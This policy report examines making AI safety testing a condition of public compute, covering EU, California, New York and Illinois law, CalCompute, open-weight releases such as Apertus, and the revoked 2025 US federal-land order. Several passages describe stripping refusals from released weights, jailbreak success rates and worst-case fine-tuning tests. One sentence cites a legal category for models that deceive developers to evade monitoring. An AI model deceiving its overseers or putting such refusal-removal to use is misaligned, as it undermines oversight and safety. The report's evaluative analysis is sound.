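The last reason is that a legislature should decide, in public, whom the state may compel. Bristol can rewrite Isambard-AI's terms on its own, and the White House kept its testing framework secret. In California, by contrast, anyone can compare successive drafts of the state's AI law in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). One draft would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but the final text does not. The public can see that lawmakers dropped the requirement, but a funding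 agency could have put it in a contract without a vote.

### What the EU and three US states require

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closest to compulsory government testing. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add other models to the category. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

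The developer does all of that testing itself. The government's role comes in Articles 91 to 93, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a software interface or to the source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

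The AI Act lets the Commission test a model when it has reason to worry, but the Commission does not have to test any model, and developers do not have to wait for it before releasing one. A testing condition could make testing routine.

California's law has no equivalent. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk and how it uses outside assessors. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new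 version and its reasons within 30 days.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If none were, it can comply by saying so. Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts about the model, such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. About every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

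Frontier developers of any size must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but most of these incidents happen too late for reporting to replace testing. They include injuries or deaths after someone steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. The only one that does not require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

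*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, defends this design. It argues that because AI changes so fast, lawmakers who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. In its view, SB 53 gives lawmakers evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to manage risks and disclose how, and by letting government check their claims. But the law gives officials few ways to check. They can read what companies send, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't entitle them to examine a model. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be about fifteen times as large. The Carnegie report itself says that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment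 ecosystem".

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 as Article 44-B of the General Business Law. Governor Kathy Hochul complained when she signed it that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, which she signed in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds its frameworks and transparency reports identical to California's.

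The main addition is a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will have power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office will also be able to approve federal rules as another way to meet the incident-reporting duty. California's statute has a similar provision, so both states could accept a federal reporting system in place of their own if Congress or a federal agency created one.

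Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and of the three states only Illinois requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and on publishing the results. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois and New York also require incident reports within 72 hours.

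Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audits a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the auditor's job as checking whether the developer has complied with the act's framework requirements. An auditor could find that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether those tests were any good. A safety institute that ran its own tests would be examining the model itself rather than the company's compliance.

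| Law | Who examines the developer or its model | Can government test the model under this law? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer tests; the Commission can step in | Yes, if the Commission chooses to (Article 92) |
| California SB 53 | The developer, which publishes summaries | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, which publishes summaries | No, though a new office can make rules and enforce them |
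| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, plus a private auditor of its compliance from 2028 | No |

### CalCompute, a public cluster in the same statute

SB 53 helps show whether lawmakers who wanted both safety duties and public compute would link the two, because it covers both. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code sets up a consortium to design a public cloud cluster called CalCompute, ideally within the University of California. The cluster is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" and to give more people access to computing power.

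Access to CalCompute does not depend on meeting the law's safety duties. The section on the cluster never mentions frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports, and the penalties for breaking the safety duties do not include losing access. When the Governor of California announced the law in September 2025, his office listed the safety duties and CalCompute under separate headings, "Transparency" and "Innovation".

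The bill's history helps explain this. CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. The version of SB 53 that the judiciary committee considered in April 2025 included CalCompute and whistleblower protections, but not yet the duty to publish a framework. Wiener told the committee that CalCompute would support research into deploying large models safely, but the bill did not propose testing what CalCompute's users built. Lawmakers added the transparency duties later, to carry out the expert group's June 2025 report. An analysis for the California Legislature described the resulting approach as "very light-touch".

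The statute still allows a testing condition. The consortium must recommend rules for using the cluster, including how to choose users and projects, and could propose a safety test as one of them. Its fourteen members are to come from universities and national laboratories, trade unions, public-interest groups and the technology field, so some would probably raise the subject. The consortium would also have to find a tester, since SB 53 does not create one.

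None of this can start until the legislature provides money. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the cluster, said that nobody had yet appointed the consortium because there was no appropriation. The consortium's report is due on 1 January 2027. In August 2026 the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, the official listing for that report, showed the deadline but no filing.

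If the consortium recommended that users comply with SB 53 before getting an account, the rule would change almost nothing. Developers above the 10²⁶ threshold already have to comply, and a university group below it has no duties under the act. To be useful, a condition on CalCompute access would need to set out its own test.

### Where a compute condition would still add something

The case for attaching tests to public compute is clearest in a country without a general law requiring them. In Britain, a clause in a compute agreement would give UK AISI a right it otherwise lacks to test the models of developers who sign.

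A condition on public compute could also reach smaller models. Larkfield's grant, at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is about a seventh of the EU's threshold and a seventieth of California's. The largest award in Britain's 2026 open call, 1.4 million hours, would reach a fifth of the EU's threshold. If one project had received all 8 million hours in that round, it would have just crossed the EU's threshold and reached about a ninth of California's. Isambard-AI would have to run for nearly a year and a half on one model to reach California's threshold. Conditions on supercomputer time and general laws with these thresholds therefore cover almost entirely different models, and a government could have both without much duplicate testing.

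A model might also fall outside the law for reasons other than its compute total. SB 53 covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so it would not cover a specialised chemistry model of any size. If Larkfield instead used its whole grant to adapt a large open-weight model for chemistry, it would not become a frontier developer on the most natural reading of SB 53, because that status depends on how much compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, which describes much of what universities do on public machines. The case for making access conditional on testing is strongest for such projects in hazardous fields.

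A condition in a federal land lease could require the biggest companies to submit their models for government testing. California already makes these companies publish frameworks, and Illinois will make them hire auditors, but neither state can require government testing. In the EU, the Commission can already demand access, so a similar clause would mostly change the timing by requiring the test before release.

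A contract can also weaken a general law. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a federal lease required a company to keep its government test results secret, the company might argue that it no longer had to publish a summary of them in California. Anyone drafting a testing condition would need to specify that the state's disclosure duties still apply.

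## Open weights: publishing the model or testing it first

Under a testing condition or a testing law, the developer keeps the model and officials inspect it. People who see public compute as research funding argue instead that taxpayers have paid for science, so recipients should publish their models' weights, and preferably the training data and code too.

The developers of such models make this case most clearly. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. It criticizes most "open" models for being only open-weight, since their developers release the parameters but reveal little about the data. The project's own "complete transparency", it says, "enables audits at every step of our model development". OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that trains language models on Europe's public supercomputers, sets a similar standard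 in *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*. It calls its models "truly open", "including data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics".

Politicians have taken up the argument for their own reasons. When the EU chose a consortium in June 2026 to build a large open model on public compute, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the project was about shaping AI "with openness, trust and strategic autonomy at its core" (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

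Requiring companies to publish their weights also addresses Davies and Vipra's worry that private firms would capture the value of public investment, because competitors and local universities can then use the weights too. A safety test does not prevent that, since a company can pass the test and then sell the model.

Supporters of publication can also support testing, because published weights give evaluators the unrestricted access that safety institutes otherwise have to negotiate for. Published data also lets evaluators look for the source of a dangerous ability, but publication gives everyone else the same access on the same day.

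### What European programmes ask recipients to publish

The largest set of examples comes from EuroHPC JU, the EU body that buys and runs supercomputers. It also oversees the AI Factories, centres that offer computing time, data and training around those machines. There were 13 by June 2025. The *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of machine time to go to industrial users, with free access for small AI companies, and up to 25% to AI for science.

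Most of these users do not have to publish a model. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, users generally commit to crediting the machines in their publications, contributing to events and submitting a report afterwards. These general commitments do not include publishing weights or safety testing, though individual calls can add conditions.

An earlier call for AI projects went a little further. EuroHPC JU (2024) required groups to promise not to use their results for military purposes and to submit a final report within three months of the end of a project. EuroHPC JU could publish the report after a year. If a group did not submit it, all its members risked being excluded from future awards. A testing condition would need a similar penalty, which EuroHPC JU was already prepared to impose for a missing report.

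The rules for scientists are looser than the phrase "open science" suggests. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* offers European organisations machine time for "Open Science research". But POLARIN's *Open access guidelines* (2025), written for a polar research network, explain that Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, doesn't require researchers to publish, only to make whatever they do publish free to read. Requiring models built with public compute to be public would therefore go further than European science funding normally does.

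EuroHPC JU's selection rules don't include a safety review either. Its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) focuses on "ethical" AI, but reviewers score excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation. When the Commission first proposed the AI Factories, it planned to accept only start-ups' proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI, according to Science Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’*. Under that kind of rule, as in Britain, reviewers judge a plan before the model exists.

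The EU requires more in return for larger grants of computing time. In its Large AI Grand Challenge, five winning teams had a year to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters on a European supercomputer. *Large AI Grand Challenge*, from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, advertised 2 million GPU-hours for each project on LUMI, a machine in Finland. In return, the winners had to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, so a winner that published its findings could keep its weights private.

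The 2026 competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, dropped that alternative. It offered a single winner up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) lists open weights, an open architecture and "full alignment with the EU AI Act" among the conditions. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) says the Commission expects "open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses. Neither announcement mentions a safety test before publication. On 19 June 2026, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn.

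Alignment with the AI Act could still lead to tests if the model is large enough to fall under the Act's systemic-risk rules. But EUROPA's prize terms weaken the Commission's power to have a dangerous model withdrawn from the market, because copies others had already made would still work even if the consortium took down its own download page.

### Apertus, a public model from start to finish

The Swiss model Apertus is an example of a full publication policy. Its developers published almost everything and described how they tested it. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and other Swiss institutions. They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in September 2025.

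They trained it on Alps, the Centre's supercomputer, which has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI. The larger model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it in languages other than English. The run used up to 4,096 chips at a time. The team estimates that it used 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about two-thirds of the total at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Not counting failures and downtime, it took around 6 million GPU-hours, more than four times the largest award in Britain's 2026 open call.

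Under a permissive licence the team released:

- the final weights of both sizes, in a raw "base" version and an "Instruct" version that follows instructions
- intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training
- the training code, and scripts that let others rebuild the training data
- the evaluation software.

Much of the team's care before release went into the training data. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied their January 2025 preferences to older copies of the web too. It filtered out personal information and toxic text. It also trained the model with the "Goldfish" objective, which hides some tokens from the learning process so that the model cannot easily memorise long passages. In tests on book extracts that appeared up to 128 times in the training data, the model recalled them no better than unfamiliar books. The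 exceptions were mostly famous texts such as Shakespeare and the Bible, which appear all over the web in slightly different forms.

These protections are in the weights, so they remain after the model is published. But they address copyright and privacy, while a safety institute would be more interested in weapons and hacking.

The team itself tested the Apertus Instruct models for dangerous behaviour, using standard question sets on bias, toxic language and harmful requests. On HarmBench, whose harmful requests cover topics including biological weapons and cybercrime, the larger model scored 31.9, where lower is better. That was worse than most other fully open models, such as the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM at 8.0, but better than Meta's Llama 3.3 at 38.8. Apertus scored 10.3 on direct requests but 36.2 on requests that used simple tricks people have devised to get past refusals.

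The team also probed the models by hand on subjects that included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in languages with little online text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found "potential for improvement" but nothing that would have justified delaying the release. They do not mention a government institute or any other outside evaluator when describing this testing.

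The Apertus developers disclosed that their main multilingual safety test covered 12 languages, although the model was trained on more than 1,800. They also chose not to make the models resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals), because anyone with the weights can undo such training. They left that protection to whoever builds a product with Apertus, and advised users to do more testing before deploying it.

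### Why the order matters

Apertus's developers explain that safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the knowledge behind the refused answers in the weights. Someone with a copy can train the model a little further on examples of compliance, and the refusals fade.

With Apertus, an attacker could skip even that step, because the team also published the base model, the version from before it was trained to be an assistant. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* similarly announced a 9-billion-parameter base model trained on Leonardo, along with its data, code and training logs. The assistant version was still to come. The base model is often the more useful release for researchers, but publishing it makes a safety test of the assistant version almost irrelevant to deliberate misuse.

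If UK AISI finds a weakness two weeks after release, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, a company that hosts the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards that night or switch the model off. It can also watch for suspicious use and close accounts. Once the weights are published, nobody can do any of this for the copies already in circulation.

Testing a published model, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2, can still warn others about what attackers now have. The Apertus team set up a public page where users can report bad outputs, and those reports can improve the next version. But neither the tests nor the reports can make the released version safer, so a funder that pays for both publication and testing should make sure the testing comes first.

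### Testing for the worst case

A useful test of an open-weight model has to imitate what an attacker could do with the files. Testers need to remove the Instruct version's refusals instead of only measuring how often it refuses. They then need to train the model to be as good as possible at the dangerous task, give it tools such as web search, and measure how well it does the task.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and his colleagues at the company, calls this method "malicious fine-tuning". The resulting model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss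 might have added to what was available in biology, but not by much.

This is much stronger evidence than a refusal score, and other developers could copy the method. But OpenAI tested its own product and decided what to do about the result. The result also depends on the training methods of mid-2025, and the weights will remain available as those methods improve. A cautious tester would therefore want some margin between the measured ability and the level that causes concern.

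Most university groups also lack the resources for this test. It requires people who understand weapons or hacking, a good deal of additional computing, and a secure place to keep a model that the testers have deliberately made dangerous. If a government made publication a condition of public compute, it would be reasonable for the government to pay for the test too. A few per cent of the original award might cover the computing.

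### Four ways to have both

A government that wants both open weights and testing before release could set a deadline for the tests. The developer would hand over the finished model, give testers perhaps four weeks (enough for everything except UK AISI's expert stage), and then publish. For Apertus, which its team estimates would take about 90 days to train on a well-prepared system, the delay would be noticeable but bearable. A deadline protects researchers from delays at a slow or understaffed institute. But it also means the model is published on schedule even if testers have just found something alarming and want another month, so the rule needs an exception for serious findings and someone with the authority to invoke it.

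A capability threshold reverses the burden of proof by making publication the default. Only a model that exceeds a set level in worst-case testing stays private. Most projects would never come near that level, and a quick screening test could clear them. The level is hard to set, however. If officials compare each model with those already available, as Wallace's team partly did, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, and the increases can add up. A fixed level avoids this, but it may look pointless once a foreign developer has published something more capable. The public should still get something from a model that stays private. Winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, for example, could publish their findings instead of the model.

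Staged release lets people use a model before they can copy it. The developer might host it for a few months, or share it with a small group of outside researchers, as Heim and Anderljung suggested, and publish the weights if no serious problems turn up. The hosted stage is useful because the developer can still withdraw the model. Releasing a small version first is less helpful, since a larger model may have abilities that the small one lacks. Staging also has drawbacks for science, because researchers need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and a public university would have to pay to host its model for outside users.

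The last option is to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that an attacker has less dangerous knowledge to extract. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, including researchers from UK AISI, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters by filtering out text related to biological threats before training. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than earlier safeguards had, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

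Unlike the other three, filtering is something a funder of public compute can ask for in the application, when it still has the most leverage. Apertus shows that a public project can filter trillions of tokens, although its filters targeted toxic and private material, not weapons knowledge. Filtering suits a general language model, whose users will hardly miss a small amount of specialised virology. It would ruin a virology project, and it would do little for Larkfield's chemistry model, which needs much of the knowledge a filter would remove.

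Of the four, a fixed threshold with a deadline for the test seems the best basis for large awards, because it allows most models to be released quickly and gives testers a reason to look closely at the few that might be dangerous. Filtering could be added for general-purpose models. Staged release is worthwhile mainly when a test gives an unclear result.

### Most public models are far from the frontier

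Supporters of immediate publication can reply that models trained on public compute rarely pose the risks that testing before release is meant to catch. Most are much weaker than the best commercial models, and anyone looking for dangerous help would download something better. Delay, however, does definite harm, because doctoral students and small companies have deadlines and an academic consortium may lose its staff when a grant ends.

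The evidence on Apertus supports them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level, four-option science questions, the 70-billion-parameter version got 30.6% right, when guessing would give about 25%. Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that anyone could already download, got 59.6%. Targeted training would probably have raised Apertus's score, but an attacker would seem to have little reason to start with it. A month of expert testing before the release would have taken up specialists' time and almost certainly changed nothing.

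Most EuroHPC projects are smaller still. According to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, companies that need up to 50,000 GPU-hours can get approval within four working days. Such projects use less than 1% of the GPU-hours that Apertus used. A compulsory two-week test after each one would take longer than getting the machine time. A policy brief by the think tank Interface, *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), found the AI Factories suited to research on training medium-sized models, but not enough to boost commercial AI at scale across the EU. The reply is therefore convincing for general language models that universities train from scratch on public machines, and a short automated check should be enough for them.

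This argument is much less convincing for a project that starts from someone else's model. The 50,000 hours that would produce only a weak model from scratch are more than enough to adapt a strong open-weight model to a particular task. How close the result is to the frontier then depends on the original model, so officials can learn little from the size of the award. The risk also depends on the model's subject. EuroHPC JU lists life science and cybersecurity among the AI Factories' priority sectors, and a specialised model in either field could be more useful to an attacker than Apertus while scoring badly on general tests.

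EUROPA is the clearest exception, because the Commission asked for a model that would outperform the best existing systems. Whether it will meet the Act's systemic-risk threshold depends on more than its total size, because the competition favoured "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per token for each parameter in use. If EUROPA trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus did, it would reach the threshold with about 110 billion parameters in use at a time, little more than a quarter of the competition's minimum total parameter count.

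The consortium may well fall short of the Commission's ambition, as others with far more money have. But if it succeeds, an EU institution will have paid for a frontier model whose weights the developer must publish, and the announced terms don't require a government tester to examine it first. The Commission has time to change that, because the compute award lasts a year from the summer of 2026 and the AI Office could agree on a worst-case test with Domyn while the model is still in training.

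## Would a condition last and set a precedent? The US federal-land order of 2025

On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which invited companies to build data centres for the most advanced AI on federal sites. Owners and operators would have to sign an agreement on government evaluation of the models. President Trump revoked the order 190 days later, apparently before any company had signed a lease under it. This is the only known case of a government making model testing a condition of an infrastructure deal, so it is the main evidence on whether such a condition can survive a change of government and whether it would set a precedent for other deals.

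### What the order offered

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. The order *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Secretaries of Defense and Energy until 28 February 2025 to each find, if possible, at least three suitable sites. They were to invite proposals by 31 March and announce winners by 30 June. The target was to start construction by 1 January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

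Only "frontier" data centres qualified, meaning those that could develop a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art within a reasonable time. This definition aimed the condition at the largest developers, and Biden's bar would have risen as the state of the art advanced. The EU and California use fixed FLOP totals, which more developers will pass as chips improve.

The offer included no money. Companies would pay market value for the land, build everything at their own expense and cover the cost of the agencies' environmental reviews. In return they would get a site, and agencies would try to issue all the construction permits by the end of 2025. A company struggling to find enough electricity might value that highly, but it is a smaller benefit than free computing time, and the government attached far more conditions to it.

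Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site, so testers could have learned about a large model long before it existed. But none of the sixteen criteria for choosing winners specifically concerned a company's willingness to have its models tested. The closest were the "safety and security measures" proposed for the site and a catch-all for other national-security considerations.

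### The clauses on models

Section 4(h) listed ten terms for the leases or contracts, and three of them dealt with the models or their weights.

Section 4(h)(v) set the testing condition. Companies owning or operating a frontier data centre on a federal site would have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, "to facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" to assess "national-security or other significant risks". The memorandum would cover models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it would apply to a model trained elsewhere once someone ran it there.

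A lease binds both sides, but a memorandum of this kind usually creates no legal duty. If the lease required only a signed memorandum, a company could sign one and then put off every request from the testers without breaching the lease. The order told the Secretaries to write terms that would "accomplish" its aims, so a drafter could have added a duty to cooperate, but the order did not require one.

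The clause also left out most of what would make a test useful. It did not require companies to submit a model before release or supply a version without safeguards. It set no timetable and did not require anyone to publish the findings. It also gave no one the power to stop or delay a release, so it provided for information-only testing at most.

The order also left a gap when one company owned the data centre and another built the models. It bound private companies that contracted with the Defense or Energy Department. A property firm that rented space to an AI developer would sign the memorandum, but the developer might not, and the property firm could hardly give testers a model it did not own. To close the gap, the firm would have had to put a matching duty into its customers' contracts, which the order did not require.

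Section 4(h)(vii) called for "regularly recurring assessments of the national-security implications" of models developed on federal sites. Repeated assessment could catch changes made after release, but the clause did not cover models developed elsewhere or say which agency would do the assessments. Its stated aim was to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and it also required companies to offer the government access to their models at no worse than market rates. Officials could have satisfied the clause by assessing how useful a model would be to the Pentagon, without looking for dangers to the public.

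To prevent theft, Section 4(h)(iv) required companies to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security that protected everything at the site, including model weights. NIST and the institute would choose from existing standards, and the institute would write new guidelines for frontier training. This was the strongest of the three clauses, because a company either meets a standard or fails it. The order also told the Defense Department to issue regulations within a year on protecting the hardware at its sites, with penalties, and told the Energy Department to impose much the same rules where the law allowed. The evaluation clause had no equivalent regulations.

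Section 4(h) required the Secretaries to impose all ten terms only "to the extent consistent with their respective authorities" and with national defence, national security or the public interest. The departments' leasing powers come from laws about land, so a company could have argued that a power to lease surplus property does not include a power to inspect software. A Secretary who believed that tests would slow American companies could have cited national security as a reason to leave them out. Under Section 11, nobody could sue the government for failing to carry out the order. A new administration could therefore drop the testing condition without revoking the order.

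### Six months on paper

Trump signed his own AI order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, but at first left Biden's land order in force. In April the Department of Energy asked companies about building on 16 of its sites. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) cited Trump's January order as the policy it served. Biden's deadline for inviting actual proposals had passed a week earlier.

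Much of Biden's plan was still recognisable. Like Biden, the department hoped that construction would begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It suggested that companies might bear all the costs, including grid upgrades. It also asked whether they would share computing resources with researchers. Biden had gone further, requiring companies to plan to make spare capacity available to start-ups.

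The testing condition had no such successor. The department's ten categories of questions covered sites, data-centre design, energy, the grid, contract terms, collaboration, the local economy, environmental documents, possible obstacles such as cybersecurity, and relations with local communities and tribes. The department asked what purpose a data centre would serve and whether research would take place there, but not whether a company would let anyone evaluate its models, though respondents could raise the subject themselves.

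Trump revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025 in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order does this in one sentence, without giving a reason. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), said Biden's order would have burdened data centres on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion).

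The complaint about climate was fair, because Biden's order would have made each company obtain enough new clean power to match its data centre's electricity use hour by hour. The complaint about DEI has less support. The order uses the word "diversity" once, about the geology of sites for geothermal power. The closest things to DEI requirements are its terms on labour standards, consultation with Native American tribes and avoiding places with polluted air.

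Trump's order kept the offer of federal land but did not include a term on evaluating models. It also directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives, for large data-centre projects. A company could hope for more public help than Biden had offered, with fewer conditions.

### Four solicitations and no known test

The next day, the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) named four sites for the first projects: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All have a history of nuclear work. The department invited proposals for the sites one by one between September and November 2025.

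The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists technological readiness, financial viability and plans for getting through regulation and permitting as criteria for judging Oak Ridge proposals. The department's Paducah notice uses identical wording, and neither notice mentions testing models. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power* summarises all four solicitations for prospective bidders. It doesn't mention testing models either, although it quotes a long description of what the lease is for, covering buildings, chips, cooling, power and eventual demolition.

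A testing requirement could still be in a solicitation's annexes or a draft lease. That seems unlikely, because having to let the government examine a tenant's models would be unusual in a property deal, and bidders' lawyers would have good reason to point it out.

By late summer 2026 two of the four sites had a chosen developer. On 20 July the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it had picked the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River. The planned one-gigawatt data centre would run first on gas and later on nuclear energy. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the agency described this as a selection for negotiations, not a final lease award.

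The department chose the investment firm Brookfield for the Paducah site. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) promoted the project as a source of about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site* says Brookfield "will lease land from the DOE", which suggests that Brookfield had not yet signed a lease. The campus would draw up to 1.8 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.35 million homes.

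Idaho was due to select its winners by 19 December 2025, but these mid-2026 reports name none. *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, by Pounds in the environmental journal Hellbender Press (August 2026), reports that the department decided not to accept the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. None of these reports mentions a signed lease at any of the four sites.

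The slow pace would have delayed Biden's condition too. WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) expects construction at Paducah to end in 2031, and POWER gives 2032 for the full campus. Some of the data centre may open earlier, but a testing condition on federal land would have to stay in force for years before there was a model to test.

### Why the condition was easy to lose

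The order's biggest weakness was its timing. Biden signed it in his last week in office, and the winners and lease frameworks were not due until 30 June, so every decision that could have made the testing clause binding on a company was left to the next administration. If he had signed it a year or two earlier, a few companies might have signed leases before the handover, and Trump would have had to deal with those contracts as well as an instruction he could cancel.

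Biden had also bundled the testing clause with demands that his successor opposed. Only three of the ten lease terms directly concerned testing models or protecting their weights. The other seven covered the construction schedule, clean power, costs, foreign investment, computing for start-ups, clean-energy research at the sites, and American-made chips. Trump could reject the package on climate grounds without explaining what was wrong with testing. If Biden had put the three model terms in a separate order, the White House would at least have had to give a reason for removing them.

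There is some evidence that a separate testing condition might have survived. The administration that revoked the order kept the government's testing centre, and the centre's voluntary agreements with developers continued and grew, so officials evidently saw some value in examining models.

But the same officials had several chances to restore the testing condition on its own. The department wrote its information request and four solicitations after Trump took office, and by all published accounts it left testing out each time. Trump's June 2026 order then created a voluntary scheme and expressly ruled out reading it as mandatory. Bundling helps explain why the testing clause disappeared without debate in July 2025, but not why nobody put it back. The simpler explanation is that the administration did not want to make testing compulsory.

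### What would have lasted longer

A statute is the hardest of the alternatives to undo because Congress has to pass another law to repeal it. The Energy Department's leasing powers show how long one can last. According to POWER, the Paducah solicitation relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the 1993 Hall Amendment, which lets the department lease property it no longer needs. Biden's order could rely on the same kind of authority, and no one had to act for those laws to outlast it.

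These laws permit leasing but contain no provisions on AI models. If Congress only allowed the department to ask for tests, each new Secretary could decide whether to do so. To prevent that, Congress would have to make testing a required term of any lease for a frontier data centre. It would also have to fund the testers, because a program created by law can sit idle without money, as California's CalCompute has.

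A signed lease is easier to obtain, because only an agency and a company have to agree to it. A president can't cancel it by revoking the order that led to it, and its term can be long. Perkins Coie notes that the department expected AI data centres to operate for ten years or more. If Paducah is complete in 2032 and runs for a decade, its lease will span four presidential elections.

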